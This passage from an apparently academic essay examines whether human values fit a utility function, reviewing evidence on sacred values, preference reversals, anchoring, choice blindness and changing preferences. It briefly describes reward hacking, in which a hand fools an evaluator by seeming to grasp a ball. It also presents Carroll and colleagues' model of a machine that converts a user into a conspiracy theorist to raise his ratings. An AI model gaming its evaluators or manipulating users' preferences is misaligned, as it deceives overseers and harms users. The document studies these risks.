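Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and moving smoothly. An evaluator gives 12 to a clip in which she believes the hand did both, and 10 to one in which she believes it grasped the ball but moved jerkily. Given her beliefs, a machine can infer that she values grasping at 10 and smoothness at 2. If the hand in the first clip was really just in front of the ball, that clip was worth only 2 by her values. A machine that took her ratings at face value would learn to value this trick at 12.

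The method doesn't always identify the values. If the evaluator believed the hand had done both things in every clip, her ratings would show only that the two features were worth 12 together. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across clips that every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes occurred.

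This paper is theoretical and doesn't test its assumptions on people. Its most demanding assumption is that the machine knows the evaluator's features and what she believes about each clip. Lang and Forré accept that this is unrealistic, but they show that a different set of features can be enough if a linear translation connects it to the evaluator's features in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest looking for such features inside large AI models. Their proposal therefore needs something like the shared concepts that Wentworth and Lorell hope for.

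The values are also assumed to be additive. If the evaluator cared about smoothness only when the hand had grasped the ball, separate values for smoothness and grasping could not represent her preferences, and someone would have to add a feature for the combination.

### Inferring values from other values

Most of what Martin cares about will never show up in his behaviour. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but no one has ever seen him avoid one. Paul de Font-Reaulx calls predicting values like this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Statistics can help predict some of them. For example, Spotify can recommend a band you have never heard because many people have tastes like yours. But this won't work for new technologies or disasters that have never happened.

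People predict such values easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten his health, which he surely values. De Font-Reaulx thinks a machine could reason in the same way if it modelled how a person's values depend on one another. On his account, a person values an outcome partly for its own sake and partly for the difference it makes to other things:

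V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of outcome o, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the things it affects according to the person's own causal model of the world. The impact of o on x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the same quantity if o does not occur:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)].

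The probabilities are the person's own. They should describe what would happen if someone brought o about, because an outcome can be a sign of something without causing it.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes that her risk is 5% with the vaccine and 20% without it. The impact of being vaccinated is

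[−100 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95] − [−100 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80] = −5 + 20 = 15.

If the sore arm is worth −2 in itself, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0, and the vaccination would be worth −2. The standard method for calculating values in reinforcement learning adds up the total future value of a situation, so it would not isolate the vaccine's contribution.

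A machine can use the formula in both directions. Given how much Miriam dislikes flu and what she believes about the vaccine, it can predict that she will want the vaccine. From her beliefs and her decision to get vaccinated, it can infer that the benefit outweighs the sore arm, so having flu must be at least 2/0.15, or about 13, worse for her than not having it. Given how much she dislikes flu, it can also predict how she would value things she has never considered. For example, a painless new nasal spray that reduces the risk to 1% should be worth 20 − 1 = 19 to her.

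An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm might instead infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then predict that she would want the vaccine even if she were immune, and it would have no basis for predicting that she would want the spray.

De Font-Reaulx assumes that people value many things because of what they expect those things to lead to. He cites neuroscience research that explains much of human motivation through calculations of expected value. He does not test whether his formula predicts what real people want, so the numerical version of the theory remains a proposal.

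Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to the formula. If we reverse the sign of every intrinsic value, every other value in the network reverses too. An anti-rational Miriam who loved flu would also get vaccinated, and a machine that started with the wrong sign would infer that she would hate the spray. A machine can infer more of Miriam's values from those it already knows, but it needs some correct values to start from.

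De Font-Reaulx himself raises another difficulty. Suppose a man values smoking because he falsely believes that it barely affects his health, and he would stop if he knew the truth. The formula gives smoking a much lower value under accurate beliefs than under his own. A machine that had recovered his intrinsic values perfectly could calculate both values, but it would still have to decide which to act on.

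## Values of different kinds that resist a common scale

Most reward learning methods put everything a person cares about on one scale, on which enough of one good thing can make up for losing another. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022) that this is too simple. He complains that in standard utility theory there is no fundamental difference between a taste for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against eating pork. He is concerned with the variety of values within one person, who may have a food preference, a religious taboo and a career ambition at once.

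Miller imagines a working mother telling a household AI that she likes chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, her baby's safety, promotions at work, criminal justice reform and Mass on Sundays. He thinks the AI would do better if it distinguished these as different types of value, because categorising helps with learning, generalising and deciding. He lists six ways that types of value differ.

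- Trade-offs: people treat wedding vows and religious commandments as closed to bargaining, but they readily trade one hotel or film for another.
- Inference: some values predict others. If you know that a man is an Orthodox Jew, you can guess a lot about what he eats and little about which films he likes.
- Signalling: hardly anyone lies about preferring an aisle seat, but people often profess political and religious values that they don't live by.
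- Inheritance: genes explain part of the variation in every value that behaviour geneticists have studied, but how much they explain depends on the type.
- Transmission: cuisines, fashions and religious rituals spread in different ways, some mainly from parents to children and some among people of the same generation.
- Development: disgust at certain foods may be fixed by the age of ten, while religious belief may waver in adolescence and settle after marriage.

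Miller suspects that a powerful enough algorithm could learn the different types of human value from records of behaviour, but he worries that nobody would know whether it had. An algorithm that passes every test on food and films might still fail on religion, so he wants testers to list the types of value and check each one.

In the comments on the essay, someone who works on value learning replied that a utility function can already represent how a person with a taboo behaves. If Miller wanted more than that, the commenter said, he seemed to want a label inside the machine reading "religious taboo", even if the label changed nothing. The commenter agreed that a machine would learn faster by understanding different values in different ways, but thought Miller overrated human programmers, because it would be just as hard to tell whether hand-designed categories captured what matters. Miller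 agreed that a label would be pointless unless it affected how the machine learned and decided. But he argued that people treat these types of value very differently when they make decisions, so an aligned machine would have to do so too. He hadn't pictured programmers designing the categories, and he admitted that he didn't know how to build such a system.

Miller's list supports two claims. The first is that people accept trade-offs for some values and refuse them for others, which could mean that no utility function fits their values. The second is that different types of values carry over to new cases in different ways. Five of his six differences concern the second claim, which is about how to learn a utility function rather than whether one exists.

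Miller's example of vegans illustrates the second claim. Suppose three people refuse cheese, one for her heart, one because of how farmers treat cows, and one because milk protein gives him a rash. A machine that has only watched them eat would give all three the same low number for cheese. If a company then sells cheese made with milk protein from microbes instead of cows, the second person may want it, but the third still can't eat it. A utility function can represent all three people, but it needs to include blood pressure for the first, the treatment of cows for the second, and rashes for the third. As the commenter said, this is no objection to utility functions, but Miller was right that a machine that recorded only how strongly each person disliked cheese would make bad predictions.

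### Experiments on sacred values

Researchers have done more experiments on the first claim. Psychologists call a value sacred if a community considers it too important to trade for ordinary goods such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked members of student political groups to judge five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine illegal ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the illegal purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68, though libertarians expressed little outrage at either.

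In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Readers' outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert saved Johnny without hesitating and 3.43 when he did so after long thought, although the result for Johnny was the same. Other readers were told that Robert had one liver for two dying boys. They were less outraged when he agonised over the choice (3.18) than when he made it quickly (4.37).

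Tetlock and colleagues explain this with an idea from moral philosophy, that some commitments consist partly in refusing to make certain comparisons. If a stranger offered Martin $10,000 never to speak to Dana again, and Martin sat down to work out whether that was enough, he would already be less of a friend. A utility function over outcomes alone leaves this out. A function that also took into account how the decision was made could represent it, but a machine using that function would have to evaluate its own calculations along with the outcomes. The experiment also measured what people thought of Robert. As Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, what people choose may not match what they proclaim about sacred values.

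Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with more at stake, asking 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers classified participants as "moral absolutists" if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise. This group included 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students.

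Each participant read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one set given to settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank in return for a two-state treaty. The second version added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third had no money, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

Material incentives reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. A symbolic concession by the other side made absolutists less angry. For the Palestinian students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Such concessions didn't seem to make participants more confident that a deal would succeed, however.

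In the formula f(x) = U(L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x)), more of any attribute is better when the others stay fixed. If money is one of the attributes, the absolutists' reaction means that the offer must also have changed something else, perhaps by turning a sacrifice for peace into a sale. This explanation redescribes the outcomes, as regret did for the Allais choices, but it has independent support, because Ginges and colleagues predicted the reaction and identified the absolutists by a separate question. So the absolutists may well rank the deals consistently, with selling the land worse than giving it up.

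Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, used brain scans and an auction with real money. Their 43 participants chose between opposite statements in 62 pairs, ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You believe in God". In the auction, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that contradicted one of their choices, or refuse to sell that choice. On average, they put about 59% of their choices up for sale. When asked months later how they had decided, they cited "right and wrong" for 73% of the choices they had refused to sell and 28% of the others.

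The researchers had scanned 32 of the participants as they first read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell had produced more activity in two regions on the left side of the brain, one associated with judging right and wrong and the other with retrieving rules from memory. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules, without weighing costs and benefits.

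This evidence concerns psychological representation, and it is weaker than it looks. Statements that participants were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal regions linked to costs and benefits, but there was no significant difference in the other regions most closely associated with utility. The auction also paid each person the average over all the items, so selling one belief could earn at most about $1.60. Berns and colleagues reply that asking prices became less common towards $100, which suggests that a higher limit would have made little difference. But refusing to deny God for $1.60 doesn't show that someone would refuse every price. Later brain studies found less activity in regions linked to deliberation when people said they would fight and die for sacred values. However, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that researchers chose the participants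 in these studies for their extreme views.

### When the choice is reframed

People often trade values they call sacred. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine choice or as a tragic one between two sacred values. For example, Robert might say that the $1 million would save other patients. Critics had called such values "pseudosacred" because people give way when they would lose enough by holding out. Ginges and colleagues think this conclusion relied too much on giving American students unrealistic scenarios, but they agree that sacred values are not infinite, since people trade one against another.

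Even in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, people can rank packages that mix sacred and practical matters. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to measure how each group valued 256 possible deals, and both groups valued 55 of them above the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. These results describe whole groups, though, and each group may have included absolutists who rejected every deal.

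Reframing counts against the idea that sacred values have infinite weight, but it doesn't show that they fit on an ordinary scale. If Robert's budget and the patients are the same under both descriptions, someone who condemns the trade under one and accepts it under the other has ranked the same options in two different ways. The second description may have helped him notice something true that he had overlooked, or it may only have made the trade sound respectable. A machine that searched for wording that made Martin agree would learn how to persuade him, but he might still think afterwards that he had betrayed someone.

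### Absolute priority and the real numbers

Suppose, though, that somebody really refuses all trade-offs. Martin cares about his niece Ada's safety and about money, and no amount of money makes up for any loss of her safety. This is called a lexical preference because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

If there are finitely many options and no risk, a lexical preference has a utility function. Martin might rank four outcomes from best to worst: Ada safe and $10 for him; Ada safe and no money; Ada hurt and $10; Ada hurt and no money. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking. Numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options this way.

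Martin's preferences over lotteries have no expected utility representation because they violate the continuity axiom. The axiom requires some probability p at which he is indifferent between "Ada safe and no money" for certain and a lottery that gives "Ada safe and $10" with probability p and "Ada hurt and no money" otherwise. If p is 1, he prefers the lottery because of the $10. If p is less than 1, he prefers the certain outcome because the lottery might leave Ada hurt, so no value of p makes him indifferent.

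Even without averaging, no function can give each option a number that ranks the options as Martin does, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. Let x be the chance that Ada stays safe, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and suppose each value of x can come with either $10 for Martin or nothing. Martin prefers the option with the higher x, and the money matters to him only when the chances are equal.

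1. Suppose a function U gives every option a real number that matches his ranking.
2. For each x, he prefers having the $10, so U(x, $10) is greater than U(x, $0).
3. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one between U(x, $0) and U(x, $10) and call it r(x).
4. If x is greater than y, Martin prefers x without the money to y with it, so U(x, $0) is greater than U(y, $10). It follows that r(x) is greater than r(y).
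5. So every chance from 0 to 1 has its own rational number.
6. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. So U can't exist.

Martin's ranking is complete and transitive, and he could apply it without difficulty. A single number for each option can't represent it, but a vector-valued utility, which gives each option a list of numbers, can. The first number is the chance that Ada is safe and the second is the expected amount of money, and Martin compares two lists by the first number on which they differ. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences over lotteries can be represented this way, with expected values in each place, if they satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except continuity. Benavoli and colleagues propose using such a list in a machine, with the first number for obeying an instruction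 to shut down and the second for its task, so that no success at the task could justify evading the instruction.

Lexical preferences are seriously flawed as a description of people. Jonathan Baron and a co-author point out that a value with infinite utility outweighs everything else, but in practice nobody can spend everything on a single cause. If Martin drives past Ada's school to buy milk, he very slightly raises the chance that she will be hurt. Almost everything he does near her changes that chance a little, so the second number on his list would almost never affect his choices, and he would never drive to buy milk.

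Martin might instead ignore any risk below one in a million. But suppose he runs ten errands in a day, each with a risk of 0.9 in a million. Each errand is acceptable by itself, but together they carry a risk of about nine in a million, which is not acceptable. His verdict then depends on whether he treats the errands as ten decisions or one. It seems more likely that people like Martin give safety a very large but finite weight and dislike saying so. In that case, his values would fit an ordinary utility function.

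### Options that nobody can rank

Someone with lexical preferences knows which option she prefers, but other conflicts between values leave people without a ranking, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Philosophers apply the same reasoning to which option is better, not just which one a person prefers, and call it the small-improvement argument. Suppose Dana, at eighteen, has to choose between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist, and neither career is better for her. An extra $1,000 a year would improve the legal career without making it better than the musical one, so the two careers were not equally good either.

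Ruth Chang argues that the careers can still be comparable, because there is a fourth relation called parity. Her best-known argument compares Mozart with Michelangelo in creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. We can picture a series of sculptors that runs from the hopeless one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang thinks that such a small improvement can't turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. If neither is better and they aren't equal, they are on a par. The weak point is the assumption about small steps, since the same reasoning would show that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. John Broome has argued that such cases involve vagueness, so that it is indeterminate which option is better.

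Another, less interesting explanation is that Dana can't tell close options apart. Benavoli and colleagues describe a model in which a person has one utility function but can't choose between two options whose utilities differ by less than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the legal career is worth 0, the better-paid one 1.2 and music 0.6. Dana can tell that the better-paid legal career is better than the original, but she can't rank either against music, as in the small-improvement argument.

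A second raise would distinguish between the explanations. If she notices that improvement too, the best-paid legal career must be worth over 2 units more than the original. Music can't be within 1 unit of both, so she should be able to rank it against at least one of them. If she still can't, a single utility function with a fixed threshold doesn't explain her hesitation.

### Sets of utility functions

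We can represent Dana's hesitation by giving her several utility functions. She prefers option A to option B only if A has higher utility under every function. Here is an example with two functions, the first giving more weight to security and the second to music.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Law with a raise | 7 | 4 |
| Music | 4 | 5 |
| Part-time law and a local orchestra | 5.5 | 4.5 |
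| Coin toss between law and music | 5 | 4 |

Both functions rank law with a raise above law without one, but one ranks music above both legal careers and the other ranks it below both. Dana can't rank the part-time option against law or against music, yet both functions rank it above a coin toss between law and music. The set therefore predicts that she will choose the part-time option over the coin toss.

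In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that even when a person's preferences are incomplete, a single utility function can, under suitable conditions, respect all of their strict preferences, but it will also rank options that the person does not. Adding Dana's two functions together gives 9 for law, 11 for law with a raise and 9 for music. The sum correctly ranks law with a raise above law, but it also ranks law with a raise above music. Dana doesn't, so a machine that used the sum would be deciding between them for her.

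In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions avoids this. If someone's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that she finds L at least as preferable as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility. Her preferences are complete exactly when one function is enough. Because the theorem assumes continuity, it doesn't cover lexical preferences. Both theories use lists of numbers, but a lexical comparison depends only on the first number that differs, while here L is at least as preferable as M only if none of L's numbers is lower than M's.

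A set of functions also doesn't commit Dana to losing money, since people with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by remembering what they turned down. A machine can learn such a set if people are allowed to decline to choose. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, an algorithm learned two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. It recovered how each function ranked the options, but not the size of the differences between them.

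The set doesn't determine how to choose when the functions disagree. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules. The first permits any option unless another is better on every function. If Dana can choose among law, music and the part-time option, it permits all three. The second permits only options that are best on at least one function, which excludes the part-time option because law is best on the first function and music on the second. If we add the average of the two functions to the set, Dana's preferences don't change, because the average ranks one option above another whenever both functions do. But the part-time option scores 5 on the average, against 4.5 for law and for music, so the second rule now permits it. Her preferences alone therefore don't determine which options this rule permits.

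The set is also the same whether the careers are on a par, incomparable or vaguely ranked, although a person might want different help in each case. It doesn't address Miller's claim about generalising either, because we can't tell from several numbers for cheese, any more than from one, whether somebody avoids it for the sake of the cows.

Still, a set of functions is a better target for a machine than a single scale that Dana would reject. The machine could act when all the functions agree and ask her when they don't. If her values often conflict, it will have to ask often, and on some questions she may have no view until it asks.

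## Preferences that are formed when asked for, or change over time

Suppose a machine asks Martin what a weekend at his brother's is worth to him, and he says $100 in March and $150 in May. His preference may have stayed the same while his answers varied at random. He may have had no figure in mind either time and made one up from whatever the question suggested. Or he may have come to value the visits more.

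Each explanation predicts something different. Random noise goes in both directions, so if the question is repeated in the same way, the average answer will become stable. If people construct their answers when asked, the average will depend on how the question is asked, and repeating each version won't bring the averages together. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to versions. If Martin's values have changed, his new answer should last, and other ways of asking should show the same shift.

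Noise in people's choices is not a serious problem for representing values as a utility function, since reward learning methods already allow for it. But if people form preferences only when asked, there may be no preference to recover beforehand, which threatens the definiteness premise. If Martin's preferences change over time, he can still have a utility function at every moment, but he then has several, and a machine needs a way to choose which to use.

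### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared two ways of asking people about the same bets. In one typical pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth just under $4 on average.

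In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from the same utility function, the bet a student chose would also get the higher price. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

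Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain these preference reversals. In their model, a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p but sometimes gives the wrong answer, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. To fit the full set of results, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it is never more than 0.25, so no value of p works. No value of p fit the results of two further experiments either.

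They prefer the explanation that people process the bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. In this explanation, someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and doesn't reduce it enough for the chance of losing, while someone choosing can compare the bets feature by feature. In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two prizes predicted only which bet people priced higher, and the difference between the possible losses predicted only which bet they chose.

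The third experiment used real money, careful instructions and 14 students, who answered every question three times. Eleven still made the predicted reversal at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview with one student shows answers that are hard to explain as random error. He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safe bet at 400 points each time.

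The experimenter then tried to talk the eleven out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after seeing how someone could use their answers as a money pump. That person could sell them the long shot at their own price, trade them the safe bet for it, and then buy the safe bet back for less. The other two said their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

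The effect has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who had hoped to explain it away, also reproduced it in 1979.

A machine that learned from Martin's prices would therefore infer a stronger taste for long shots than one that learned from his choices, and more data of either kind wouldn't remove the difference. Somebody would have to decide which answers to trust, and that decision would be another of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

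### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

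Another experiment made sure people knew what they were pricing. Its 132 participants first listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. Some were asked whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the least they would accept to hear it again for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the gap didn't close over nine rounds. Within each group, though, prices rose with the length of the noise. Participants overall asked for about 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute.

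Ariely and colleagues conclude that a first answer can be largely arbitrary, and that people then keep their later answers consistent with it. Such people could satisfy the axioms of revealed preference without having had a preference before they were asked. This is a reason to be cautious about the high consistency scores in budget experiments, although many of those experiments had people trade money for money, which leaves less room for an arbitrary starting price.

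People seem to have known how bad the noise was compared with other annoyances, but to have put an arbitrary dollar value on it. In a version with 90 students and higher stakes, social security numbers again affected how much money the students asked for. But the numbers made no significant difference to where the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste.

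This experiment has replicated less well than the one on bets. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis re-examined the effect with ordinary goods and found only very weak anchoring, according to their abstract, which Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. Whether participants had money at stake made no discernible difference. The threefold gap for the keyboard is therefore probably not typical. But even a moderate effect is more than noise, because the irrelevant number pushes answers in a predictable direction.

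### Defending a choice one didn't make

Asking for the reasons behind an answer is the obvious way to find out whether it reflects a person's values. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how far such reasons can be trusted. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

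Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including later reports. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. Participants' explanations for choices they hadn't made were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices, and some people praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so that choice still influenced their explanations.

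Later experiments reproduced this "choice blindness", but how often people notice the swap varies widely. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents noticed at once, compared with half or more of the children who chose between toys. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils and report evidence that people may notice a swap without saying so.

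The swaps also affect preferences, but apparently not for long. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeat of the experiment in Singapore with 32 people, who noticed 17% of swaps at the time. Afterwards, they rated every face. When they had simply made a choice, they rated the face they had chosen 0.68 higher on a standardised scale than the one they had rejected. When the experimenters had swapped the faces and asked for an explanation, the gap was only 0.38. About two weeks later, 25 of the participants rated the faces again, and the gaps were 0.54 and 0.55, which suggests that the swaps had not really changed their tastes.

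This is grounds for caution about learning values from explanations, but its scope is limited because participants had little reason to care which of two strangers was prettier. Nobody has shown that Martin would defend abandoning Dana if someone told him he had chosen to.

### How stable preferences are

Measurements of people's preferences taken years apart often have a good deal in common, which we wouldn't expect if people made up all their preferences on the spot. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), the economists Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger report on a two-year study in which about 1,400 people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The overall pattern of choices hardly changed, and individuals' choices in different years were correlated, though some people's choices were unstable. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues followed people in rural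 Vietnam from 2005 to 2011 and found that those who contributed more to a public good on one occasion tended to contribute more on later ones (*Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, 2014).

How stable people's attitudes to risk appear depends on how they are measured. Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk preference and retested 109 of the adults six months later (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017). What people said about their own willingness to take risks was highly stable. Their choices in gambling tasks were much less stable and only weakly related to what they said, although economists have usually trusted choices more than self-reports.

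Psychologists also study basic values, which are broad aims such as security, achievement and benevolence. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed several thousand adults in New Zealand for three years and found that those who cared more about one of these values than other participants at the start mostly still did at the end (*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, 2016).

This kind of stability concerns how people rank relative to one another. If Martin and all his neighbours became more cautious at the same rate, his rank would stay the same even though his own utilities had changed. Basic values are also too broad to settle most decisions. Martin could value benevolence all his life without knowing what a weekend with his brother is worth to him in dollars.

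The two bodies of evidence are reasonably consistent. People have fairly lasting priorities, and they can often say which of two similar things is better. But when asked how much of one sort of thing they would trade for another, especially for money, they seem to construct the rate in response to the question. A utility function has to contain these rates, so they are the part of Martin's function that a machine is most likely to create by asking about them.

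### Choosing for a later self

Some changes in preference are too large to treat as measurement problems. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a first child. She compares them to an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but they are judging as vampires. Applied to Dana, who is deciding whether to have a child, the argument goes roughly as follows.

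1. To choose rationally by the usual standard, Dana needs to assign a value to what each option would be like for her.
2. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one.
3. So Dana cannot work out this value by imagining herself as a parent.
4. Having a child may also change what she cares about. She may prefer her present freedom now and prefer parenthood afterwards.
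5. So even a perfect forecast would leave her with two sets of preferences, and decision theory doesn't say which of them should decide.

Paul suggests that Dana should instead ask whether she wants to discover what this new life and her new preferences would be.

A common objection to the third step is that Dana can be uncertain about her own utilities, just as she can be uncertain about the weather. If the experience of people like her suggests a 70% chance that parenthood will be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it will be worth −5, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Paul replies that someone who makes such a personal choice from statistics about other people is no longer deciding from her own point of view. This reply is somewhat persuasive for Dana, but a machine can predict her experience only from evidence like this. The objection doesn't answer the fifth step,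 because calculating the 5.5 already requires assuming that the later Dana's utilities are the ones to use.

Richard Pettigrew takes up the fifth step in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves much like members of a group, and says the person should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. Suppose he now gives a poet's life a utility of 10 and an office job 4, but as a poet he would give them 2 and 6. With equal weights, poetry scores (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the office job scores (4 + 6)/2 = 5, so he should become a poet.

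However, if we double the later Derek's numbers to 4 and 12, they still represent the same preferences, but poetry now scores 7 and the office 8. To compare the two selves, Derek needs something that matters equally to both, such as avoiding a toothache. This is harder to find the more a person changes. The Derek who hates poetry also exists only if Derek becomes a poet, and it isn't obvious that the preferences of someone who may never exist should count.

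We could count only the present self's preferences, since the present self is the one who chooses. This gives a definite answer, but it would let Derek at twenty commit himself to forty years of misery. A single utility function over complete lives could also exist, but somebody would have to choose its numbers, and Derek at twenty and Derek at sixty would choose different ones. How much weight to give each age's preferences is a further value judgment that his utilities at either age don't contain.

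### When a machine can change the person

Having a child changes people without anyone planning the new preferences. A machine that Martin uses every day could learn which preferences are easiest to satisfy and steer him towards them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a formal model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Besides the state of the world s, it has a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things. After each action a, the model gives the probabilities

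T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so the machine's action can change both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and two of these can give the same event different scores.

In their example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally scores seeing the theories at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores seeing more of them at +100. If the machine stops, he goes back to normal. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the machine maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps then earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the machine will convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

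Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which a machine can permanently change a person. They prove that if the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a machine that adds up the person's scores over time will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making the machine plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence raises scores immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

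They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Favours any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
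| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the machine | Gives up on helping them to change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the machine can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody picks | Somebody has to pick it |
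| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

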